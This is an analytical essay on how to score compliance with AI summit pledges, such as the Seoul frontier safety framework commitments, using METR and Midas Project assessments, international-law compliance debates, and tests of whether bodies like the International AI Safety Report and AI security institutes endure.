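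The evaluator first has to decide which companies to count. Sixteen signed in May 2024, and the official list now has 20. The UK government added companies to it on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that some of the added companies were Chinese. If the four later signatories signed when their names appeared, they had three days to write a framework, so it would be fairer to give them a later deadline or score them separately.

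METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (updated December 2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) names the same twelve as having fulfilled the pledge. That leaves eight signatories without a framework. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) also count eight, including all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

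Zhang and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026, but the count of published frameworks they cite dates from December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 but covers only seven of the 20 signatories. The institute still found no framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, or from the French company Mistral.

If each party earns +1 for publishing any framework and −1 for not publishing one, the score is (12 − 8) / 20 = +0.20, or 60%. When nobody gets a 0, the percentage is the share of parties that complied, here 12 out of 20. This score doesn't account for the deadline, because it counts every framework that existed in December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit. To reward punctuality, an evaluator would need each framework's publication date and a rule for scoring late frameworks, perhaps as 0.

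Some cases are also hard to classify. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither is among METR's twelve, but a lenient judge might score both as partial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, but by July 2026 the institute listed it as not published. Z.ai may have withdrawn a document, or the institute may have changed what it counts as a framework. A written definition from the start would have made it clear which had happened.

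### Scoring what the frameworks contain

If scorers only count published frameworks, a company gets credit for publishing almost anything under the right title. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the pledge, complained that people paid almost no attention to what such policies contained or whether companies followed them. The Seoul text does require companies to define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and commit "not to develop or deploy" a model if they cannot.

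METR's comparison makes it possible to score some of this by checking each framework for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of the model against theft, and conditions for halting development or deployment. Six of the twelve frameworks contain all nine: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's has eight, while Cohere's has four and lacks capability thresholds and conditions for halting. If the six complete frameworks earn +1 and the other six earn 0, the score drops to −0.10, or 45%.

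An evaluator might prefer a shorter test, based only on thresholds and halting conditions, because METR did not design its nine elements to test the Seoul pledge. The result would depend on how the evaluator reads "develop or deploy". If a framework must contain conditions for halting both development and deployment, the same six pass. If conditions for halting either one are enough, Amazon, Magic and xAI also pass, and the score rises to +0.05. Requiring both is the more natural reading, because a promise not to do one thing or another normally rules out both.

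| Rule for full compliance | Full | Partial | None | Score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any published framework | 12 | 0 | 8 | +0.20 | 60% |
| Same, for the 16 original signatories only | 10 | 0 | 6 | +0.25 | 62.5% |
| Same, with IBM and Samsung as partial | 12 | 2 | 6 | +0.30 | 65% |
| Thresholds, and halting of either development or deployment | 9 | 3 | 8 | +0.05 | 52.5% |
| All nine of METR's elements | 6 | 6 | 8 | −0.10 | 45% |
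| A stricter test that only four pass (illustrative) | 4 | 8 | 8 | −0.20 | 40% |

Every row except the second describes the same 20 companies. A host who wanted good news could choose 65% and a critic could choose 40%, both with defensible arithmetic. For December 2025, 45% is a better summary than 60%, because the pledge explicitly requires frameworks to include thresholds. Even 45% may overstate compliance, because METR records whether an element is present but does not grade its quality.

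The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that monitors technology companies, did grade quality, and published grades for the 16 original signatories nine days after the Paris summit opened. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, and even the better frameworks had vague risk thresholds. Meta was among the ten, although its framework contains all nine of METR's elements. The assessments' different dates may partly explain this, but a framework can also mention every required subject and still say too little about some of them. Letter grades show such differences better than a three-point scale, but they depend more on the grader's opinion. Some companies publish far more supporting material than others, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reduces one source of unfairness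 by assessing only the frameworks themselves.

Scores for content can also fall after the deadline. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Moving all four companies from full to partial would lower the score from −0.10 to −0.30 (35%). The Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches if they publicly explain why, but it also contains the commitment not to develop or deploy, so an explanation hardly makes up for removing that commitment. None of these scores measures whether companies changed their conduct beyond publishing a document.

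### Declarations that resist scoring

The governments' declarations are much harder to score. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, the signatories resolve to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". This pledge passes the second step of the procedure because "resolve to support" expresses an intention to act. The fourth step, writing the tests, is difficult because the pledge does not specify whether support means money, staff or public approval, how much each country must provide, or by when. The network is also to include existing collaborations, so a country that already took part in one could claim to have complied on the day it signed.

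An evaluator could supply the missing details, for example by giving +1 to a country that funds research with foreign partners within a year, 0 to one that only nominates an expert for the International AI Safety Report, and −1 to one that does neither. Most signatories would probably score well. But the evaluator would have added most of what was being scored, and another evaluator who required a minimum sum of money could score the same sentence very differently. The declaration's closing line, about looking forward to meeting again in 2024, is far easier to score. The Seoul summit fulfilled it, though holding a second meeting is a small achievement compared with the declaration's other aims.

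The New Delhi Declaration already raises a problem at the second step, which separates commitments from other statements. One of its sentences takes note of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and good practice. Governments take note of something by signing, so there is no later action to check. A country that never uses or contributes to the Commons has broken no promise and shouldn't be scored −1, but a +1 would reward it just for signing. The evaluator should leave the sentence out of the average and report how many others were left out for the same reason.

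Evaluators can still check on the Commons itself, as researchers did for the partnerships between governments, companies and campaign groups that came out of the 2002 Johannesburg summit. In *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (2016), Philipp Pattberg and Oscar Widerberg report that 38% of the partnerships in a sample of more than 300 were inactive or had no measurable output. Another 26% were active, but in ways that did not directly relate to their stated goals. Counting every active partnership as a success would therefore give a success rate of 62%, but checking their activities against their goals would lower it to 36%. Before the Geneva summit, an evaluator could similarly check whether the Commons has released any tools and whether they are the kind its founders announced.

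## What a high compliance score can and cannot show

In September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, G20 leaders met in New Delhi and agreed to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members it scored on that pledge the top score of +1, for an average of 100%.

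It was very hard to get less than a full score, which required a member to promote both cooperation on AI and discussion of how to govern it. The guidelines accept "verbal reference affirmation" as an action and do not require a new initiative. They also count work on international governance as cooperation, so a single act could meet both requirements. The evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI that it helped to organise nine days into the assessment period, and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI from March 2024. The Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, so the other 18 countries in the sample could have cited it too.

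The assessment period ran until 10 October 2024, so it included both the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Because the leaders had promised to keep talking, a government that merely attended one of those summits would probably have complied. The scorers correctly applied the pledge as the leaders wrote it.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that G7 members' compliance with their AI commitments averages 92%, against 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. He concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But the 92% covers only four of the 32 AI commitments that leaders made at the 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023 summits, one from each. The lowest score, 75%, was for a promise to support retraining programmes, which cost money. One of the two scores of 100% was for a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI".

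A fifth assessment, which Kirton's average leaves out, used a tougher test. G7 leaders said in 2024 that they would work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, required at least four strong actions for a +1 and counted verbal support only as a weak one. Seven of the eight members passed and France got a 0, for an average of 94%. This score probably represents more activity than the G20's 100%. But the strong actions include funding research on AI and jobs and adding AI to school curriculums, which many rich governments would have done without any summit, so even this stricter test cannot show that the promise made a difference.

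### The dispute over why compliance is high

Scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about what high compliance means. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) hold that governments generally try to carry out the agreements they make. They call this an assumption because they see no way to test it with statistics. Nobody can say, for example, how many years of Iraqi respect for Turkey's border would offset the invasion of Kuwait.

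They give three reasons for the assumption. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule rather than reassess each month whether it still benefits their country. Governments also negotiate agreements, often for years, to suit their interests. Finally, most governments feel some obligation to honour what they have signed.

Chayes and Chayes argue that governments usually fall short because of ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of those chemicals, as required. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help, so punishing them would have achieved nothing. Chayes and Chayes would instead raise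 compliance by clarifying the rules, providing assistance and making everyone's conduct visible.

Some of this fits the eight companies that signed the Seoul commitments and had published no safety framework by December 2025. IBM may believe that its existing governance practices already satisfy the commitments, which are ambiguous, and a small start-up may lack the staff to write a framework. But delay and incapacity cannot explain every case, because neither IBM nor Samsung is short of staff, and even the latest signatories had had ten months to publish one.

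Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but reject the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. They compare it to the mistake of a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, counts no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. Her orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose their agreements, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

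An agreement's depth is how far it requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues argue that many agreements with high compliance have had little depth. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 limited missile launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, which closely matched what both superpowers already planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where agreements became deeper, as in world trade and European integration, governments strengthened enforcement at the same time.

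The two sides interpret some of the same cases differently. For over twenty years, tankers ignored international limits on the oil they could discharge at sea. After 1978, a new agreement required them to carry separate ballast tanks, and nearly all shipowners complied, although the equipment was expensive. Supporters of the managerial view credit transparency, because an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Transparency and the threat of detention probably both mattered, because ports could only penalise violations that inspectors were able to detect.

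Each side's case has gaps. Downs and colleagues concede that some arms treaties of the late Cold War required deep cuts without strong enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet Union makes those cuts look deeper than they were. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Chayes and Chayes recognize that compliance is not the same as success. Members of the international whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

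### How much temptation a pledge can withstand

Downs and colleagues support their argument with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. Each would gain by keeping its own tariffs up while the other cut, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the cuts get deeper. In their example, two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. A country that cheats must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from cheating, though the punishment need not be fair or proportionate.

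A simpler calculation applies the same logic to any promise between parties that keep dealing with one another. Suppose that a party gains G once by breaking its pledge and then loses L in every later round, because others trust it less or stop cooperating. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the party gives to each round compared with the one before. Its future losses are then worth δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). The party keeps its pledge if

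**G ≤ δL / (1 − δ)**

If δ is 0.8 and L is 2, the right-hand side is 1.6 divided by 0.2, or 8. The party will keep a pledge if the temptation to break it is 5, but not if it is 10. For the party to keep the second pledge, the other parties would have to raise the loss per round from 2 to 2.5.

This calculation assumes that the other parties penalise a broken promise in every later round. If they do so for only three rounds, the party loses 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02, or 3.9 in total, so it would break even the pledge where doing so gains it 5. Penalties may not last even three rounds at the AI summits, because each host can change the subject and nobody has to raise old promises.

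The main penalty for an AI company that breaks a summit pledge is bad publicity. The model therefore predicts that companies will keep pledges that demand little of them and drop those that could make them lose a lead over competitors. The record so far is consistent with this. Most of the Seoul signatories published a framework, but four of the largest have since weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. The model does not cover parties that want to comply but cannot, so it complements rather than replaces the explanations of Chayes and Chayes.

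Depth can also reverse the ranking of two pledges. Suppose 20 companies sign both pledges in the table below. One requires only what they already do. The other requires each company to run ten more safety tests on every model than it otherwise would. Eight companies break this second pledge and run no extra tests.

| Pledge | Extra tests required per company | Companies that kept it | Compliance score | Extra tests per model, all companies |
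|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Deep | 10 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 120 |

Ranking the pledges by compliance favours the one that changed nothing. A host that expects such a ranking has a reason to seek weaker or vaguer pledges. In *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson analysed 5,407 scores of G20 members' compliance with 277 commitments made between 2008 and 2018. Commitments with a specific date scored about 15% lower than those without one, other things being equal. They attribute this to dates making compliance harder, but add that leaders may still want deadlines. The Seoul pledge had a deadline and the G20's AI pledge did not, so comparing their scores penalises the Seoul pledge for being specific about timing.

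### Changing the signatories or attracting the willing

Kirton and Rapson also found that commitments with strong verbs, such as "promise" or "pledge", scored about 12% higher than those with weak ones, such as "support". They suggest that strong language may create a sense of urgency, but warn against assuming that it causes the difference. Leaders may use strong verbs mostly for things they already intend to do.

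That possibility is an example of a selection effect, in which parties tend to commit only to what they already meant to do. Suppose seven of ten governments will test AI models whether or not they sign a pledge to do so, and the other three will not. If all ten sign, compliance will be 70%. If only the seven sign, compliance will be 100%, although all ten governments behave the same in both cases. Scorers normally assess only those who signed a summit declaration, so governments that decline to sign, as the US and Britain did in Paris, do not lower the score.

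The best-known attempt to measure a selection effect concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for differences such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans.

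von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the signatories were different to begin with. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug, so that nobody can separate its effect from the state of health that led them to choose it. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that went on to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the roughly four years beforehand. Some causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset, so von Stein built a statistical model to allow for unmeasured differences as well. Her estimate of the treaty's effect was about half of Simmons's.

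Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already expect to comply and constrain them after they join. They argued that governments normally ratify only if they expect to comply, but conditions change, and a government that has staked its reputation will try harder to resist temptation later. They also argued that some countries may have removed restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty caused part of the improvement that came before signing. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, partly because countries restricted payments more often in the years after signing than in the year they signed.

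Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with countries that did not, matching them on their records of restrictions, their economies and their openness to trade and capital. They found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they studied.

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Signatories and non-signatories, no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons's estimate from 2000 | Up to 27 points |
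| von Stein, allowing for unmeasured differences | 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries, the year after signing | 24 points |

The unadjusted gap comes from von Stein's data, in which signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. The other rows don't measure exactly the same thing, and Simmons and Hopkins attribute most of the difference between 27 and 13 to technical choices other than the treatment of selection. Their own estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 43 points, which includes von Stein's figure. The size of the effect therefore remains unsettled. But every adjusted estimate is above zero and far below 50, so a simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories would have greatly exaggerated the treaty's effect.

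An evaluator of AI summits has a harder task than either side had. Simmons and Hopkins could search more than 1,600 six-year periods for countries to compare with the signatories, but only 20 companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and few other developers resemble the largest companies that signed. The dispute over early compliance also applies to the seven developers that published safety policies five days before Bletchley.

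Governments can also change their minds after they sign. In a later study of Article VIII, the political scientist T. Camber Warren and his co-authors found that a shift in the executive's political orientation, to the left or the right, affected whether a country complied. The United States signed at Seoul under one president and refused to sign in Paris under another, so a US score partly measures whether a new government kept its predecessor's commitments.

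### Why a non-binding pledge can still matter

Several lines of research suggest that AI summit pledges can be both deep and kept, even though they are only soft law and lack the enforcement that deep commitments may seem to need.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that governments often have good reasons to prefer soft law. It is quicker to negotiate, restricts them less, and lets them learn about a problem before they commit to detailed rules. The last reason is strong for AI, because a precise rule about today's models may be useless in two years.

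Chayes and Chayes describe how a loose agreement can become a demanding one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required governments only to cooperate on research and policy to protect the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in the most damaging chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. Downs and colleagues would reply that industry was already making many of the cuts. They also give an example of a loose agreement that didn't lead to a stronger one. Mediterranean governments reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution got worse. A weak first text is therefore a reason to check whether the next one is stronger. Seoul's frameworks, which had a deadline, were a step in the right direction from Bletchley's open-ended testing pledge, but the Paris summit set no new safety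 targets.

Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer's *International Soft Law* (2010) argues that breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, but the other parties gain little from that damage. If some breaches are likely whatever the rules are, all the parties may prefer a softer agreement that makes a breach less damaging. Soft law can still influence a party that cares about its reputation, but it deters breaches less. In the earlier calculation, reducing the loss per round from 2 to 1 lowers the limit on temptation from 8 to 4, so the pledge with a temptation of 5 no longer holds.

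Legal form is also only one feature of an agreement. Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) separates it from an agreement's depth and its arrangements for monitoring and enforcement. The Vienna Convention was legally binding but required almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which included human rights provisions for Eastern Europe, was explicitly not binding, but Chayes and Chayes think human rights agreements like it helped inspire the revolutions there in the 1980s. An evaluator who marks down every AI summit pledge for being voluntary would miss such differences.

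Monitoring can be strong or weak whatever an agreement's legal form. Xinyuan Dai stresses that agreements differ widely in who collects the information. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for example, an international body carries out the inspections. Reports by the parties are a cheaper alternative, but governments often neglect them. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Montreal Protocol could not work without accurate figures, so its members and secretariat made a strenuous effort to improve reporting, and it did improve. Ministers' meetings between summits may also help a little. Kirton and Rapson found that compliance was about 4% higher when G20 ministers had met on the same subject.

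AI summits have plenty of the flexibility that Abbott and Snidal describe, and some of the conditions for reputational pressure. Companies signed the Seoul pledge by name, and groups such as METR and the Midas Project compare what the companies publish. The summits also recur, which should help.

The summits lack most of what gives such pressure its force. They have no secretariat to collect reports in a common format, no agreed session at which each party must account for its earlier promises, and no inspectors of their own. A developer can refuse access to government testers without outsiders finding out. A breach brings no penalty comparable to detaining a ship. Nearly all the pressure to comply therefore comes from concern for reputation, which works best on promises that journalists and researchers can check from outside, such as whether a document exists.

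### What to record beside every score

An evaluator can prevent most misreadings by writing down three more facts whenever they report a compliance score.

- **Precision.** Ask two people to write a test for full compliance without consulting each other. If their tests differ widely, the pledge is imprecise, and the score depends heavily on the person who wrote the test.
- **Depth.** Note what each party was already doing when it signed and whether that was changing, then estimate how much further the pledge required it to go. Downs and colleagues suggest these same two starting points, and admit that both are crude.
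- **Monitoring.** State who checked, what evidence they used, and whether they could see the promised conduct or only announcements about it.

Here is how that might look for four of the pledges discussed so far. The depth entries are judgements, and another evaluator could reasonably reach different ones.

| Pledge | Result | Precision | Depth | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20, cooperation and discussion on AI (2023) | 100% | Low | Almost none | Outside researchers, from public sources |
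| G7, equal opportunities in work with AI (2024) | 94% | Low, so the scorers supplied the test | Probably small | Outside researchers, from public sources |
| Seoul, safety frameworks (2024) | 45% or 60% in December 2025, depending on the rule | High on publication and date, lower on content | Small for companies that already had a policy, larger for the rest | Outside groups, which can read the frameworks but see little of how companies apply them |
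| Bletchley, testing before release (2023) | One of four developers by April 2024, according to Politico | Low, with no deadline | Large for developers that had never given outsiders access | Mostly private |

The G20's 100% should count for almost nothing in judging that summit, because the members could hardly have failed. Seoul's 45% deserves more weight, since some companies probably had to write a policy they did not have before. Low scores should also be judged by how demanding the pledge was. A company that breaks a demanding pledge may still have made some progress toward it, but one that breaks an easy pledge gives others a reason to doubt its harder promises.

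## Testing whether a summit created lasting institutions

Concern for reputation influences companies and governments only while somebody keeps checking what they do, and a host has little reason to do so once its turn is over. A lasting institution can take over that work. Outsiders can fairly easily tell whether a summit created one by looking for its staff, budget and publications.

### Five tests of durability

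A reader can put five questions to anything that a host describes as a lasting result:

1. Does its mandate run beyond the host's term?
2. Does it have its own staff and budget, or does it borrow both from one government?
3. Has it produced work at regular intervals, including some since the host handed over?
4. Has it survived a change of government in the country that pays for it?
5. Does anyone outside it use its work?

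The first four questions concern survival and only the last concerns usefulness, so a body could pass the first four and still achieve nothing. A citation is weak evidence of use, because citing takes little effort. A regulator adopting the body's methods is stronger evidence, and the strongest is a government or company pointing to a decision it would otherwise have made differently.

Several bodies linked to the AI summits have changed their names. This is little evidence of whether they still serve their original purpose, because a body can keep its tasks under a new name or lose them under the old one. An evaluator can instead list a body's founding tasks and check which it still performs.

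### The International AI Safety Report

This report easily passes the test of regular output. The team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with two short updates between the full editions. In August 2024 it had looked as though the report might not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited it with accomplishing a great deal in a short time, but noted that its initial mandate was short and nearly over, and that the UN was moving towards a report of its own.

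The International AI Safety Report does less well on staff and money. Its second edition, "International AI Safety Report 2026" (Bengio, Clare et al.), lists a secretariat of 14 people. Nine work for the British AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and five for Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The British government commissioned the report, and the Crown owns the copyright. The mandate is still the one leaders gave at Bletchley in 2023. A British spending decision could therefore end the report, or at least leave it in need of a new host.

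British support for the report has already survived one change of government. A Conservative government commissioned it, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 continued it. Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, contributed a foreword to the second edition, although his summit had moved away from safety. The United States backed the first full edition but declined to back the second after commenting on drafts.

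The report could withstand that loss because no government has to approve it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback and the writers decide what goes in. The text can record dissenting views where experts continue to disagree, according to the UK government's notice on the report's procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. That process is slower and lets each government try to weaken the wording, but it makes the result harder for those governments to disown.

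The report's purpose has narrowed under the same name. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the second edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. The narrower focus is arguably closer to the original request at Bletchley, so it hardly counts as a loss of purpose.

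There is less evidence that people use the report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it alongside the UN panel's report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion among policy specialists in July 2026, without naming the speakers. Participants saw growing agreement on AI's risks across international forums and thought the two reports were part of the reason. This suggests that people who work on AI policy read the report. A law, budget or testing requirement whose drafters relied on it would be stronger evidence.

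### The institutes and their network

When ministers renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute, they said it would concentrate on risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The *Third progress report*, from the institute's early months, announced that it had hired 23 researchers and begun testing advanced systems before their release. The institute still puts such testing first among its activities, and it now also has more than £15 million for research grants. But the institute is part of a government department, so ministers could close it or change its focus again.

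The American institute changed more. The Biden administration announced it the week of the Bletchley summit, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still evaluates models. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it, says that in international work it will "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

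CAISI has survived a change of president, but its standing in the United States is less secure than that suggests. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme closely related to CAISI's work, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and leaves NIST with a consultative role. They could not tell whether the scheme would connect with CAISI's evaluations or run in parallel.

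Governments announced a plan for a network of such institutes at the Seoul summit and launched it in November 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. CAISI hosted them in San Diego in December 2025, where they dropped "safety" from this name too and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

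Here the new name does describe a narrower job. The network was founded to cooperate on safety research as well as testing, but it now works mainly on how to evaluate models well. That probably helped keep the US in, because a government that distrusts talk of AI safety can still want reliable tests. The network has also kept producing work. Its members reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing after San Diego, and by July 2026 this had led to a guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

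The network's own contribution is harder to judge. NIST says the consensus reflects much of what CAISI was already doing, including its own draft guide to automated testing. If so, CAISI would have had similar methods without the network, and the gain is limited to any members that adopted them because of the network. An evaluator could check this by comparing the smaller institutes' test procedures before and after the guide came out.

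### The summit series itself

Governments frequently prefer to do without a founding treaty, though critics often treat the summit series' lack of one as a defect. Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal's *Organization without delegation* (2013) describes informal intergovernmental organisations, in which an identifiable group of states shares an explicit purpose and meets regularly but has no treaty and no independent secretariat. The G7 and G20 are the best-known examples.

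Vabulas and Snidal argue that a light structure offers the same speed and flexibility as soft law, and also lets governments keep sensitive information to themselves, stay in control and avoid paying for a bureaucracy. They consider a formal organisation better when states want to bind one another, share information widely or carry out routine work such as inspections. AI summits have so far mostly needed the advantages of a light structure, but a formal organisation is better suited to checking whether companies and governments keep their pledges.

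The G7 has met since 1975 without a permanent secretariat, so a summit series can last without one. But the G7 has a fixed membership, a known order of hosts, and leaders' personal representatives who prepare each meeting. The AI summits have a changing guest list and purpose, so they only just fit Vabulas and Snidal's definition.

Snidal also contributed to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The memo, written just before the Paris summit, said that informality had worked well so far. It had let hosts shape each meeting to suit themselves, which encouraged heads of government to invest effort in it. But it had also led to poor record-keeping and a risk that knowledge would be lost with each host's team. The memo also suggested that informal support becomes harder to sustain as membership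 grows, and attendance has since risen sharply.

The memo proposed adding structure gradually. A fully independent secretariat would offer the most continuity, but governments would have to negotiate its funding and location, and the location could cause distrust. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that provides the secretariat for another AI partnership. Governments usually create an organisation first and let it convene the meetings, as they did with the UN climate convention. The AI series began with the meetings and would have to add the organisation later. This kept costs low at the start but may complicate the later negotiations.

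*The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), by some of the same authors, reviewed what had become of this advice. It found that the series had grown in scale and participation but still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy.

| Element | Advice in January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
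|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Regions take turns, countries within them bid, and the choice is made two years ahead | Hosts announced through 2028 |
| Secretariat | A small core team stays on from one summit to the next | Ad hoc |
| Agenda | Past, present and next hosts follow a roadmap covering several years | Set by each host |
| Meetings | Annual summits, with technical and ministerial meetings in between | The update again asks for technical meetings |

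Only the first row shows clear progress. The update also repeats the memo's call for separate tracks for advanced AI and wider public benefits. Its verdict deserves some caution because the group was assessing progress against its own advice. Several members, including Bengio and Velasco, also work on the International AI Safety Report and so have an interest in a stable series. But the facts in the table are easy to check and support the verdict.

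Knowing the next host gives a government time to prepare, but it does not settle what the summit will cover. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that Swiss officials said in 2026 that the format, date and scope of their summit were still open. Of the five tests, the series passes those for regular output, since four summits have taken place, and for surviving changes of government. It partly passes on its mandate, because hosts are in place for two more meetings, and fails on staff and budget. A small team that kept a public list of earlier pledges and reported on them at each summit would correct much of this weakness at little expense.

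### What remained of the Nuclear Security Summits

A summit series can also have lasting effects after it ends. President Obama launched the Nuclear Security Summits to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Forty-seven countries took part in the first summit, in Washington in 2010, and others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Like the AI summits, these produced voluntary pledges and had no secretariat.

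Because consensus tends to produce weak wording, the organisers of the Nuclear Security Summits let each government bring its own national pledge, such as giving up a stock of uranium or ratifying a convention. From 2012, groups of willing governments could also offer joint pledges, known as "gift baskets", that went further than the summit's main text. In 2014, for example, 35 countries promised to meet the aims of international recommendations on nuclear security. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign, but they could not stop the others from doing so. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then circulated the text so that more countries could join, and China and India did so in 2016.

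Governments carried out a large share of what they promised. In March 2012 the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American non-profit groups, found that countries had completed about 80% of the 67 national commitments made in 2010. Before the last summit, the White House counted more than 260 national commitments from the first three and reported that governments had implemented nearly three-quarters of them. The lower second figure doesn't show that follow-through declined, because the later pledges had had less time. It also comes from the summit's host. Governments chose their own pledges, so some of the completed ones were surely already under way when they were made.

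The last summit, in 2016, adopted plans for five existing bodies to continue the work: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two international partnerships. A contact group of officials took over coordination. An amendment strengthening the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, which the summits had urged countries to ratify, came into force about five weeks after the final meeting. The handover was only partly successful. Russia had stayed away from the last summit, and one of the two partnerships, which it led with the United States, paused its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Leaders also no longer had a regular summit for which they wanted something to announce.

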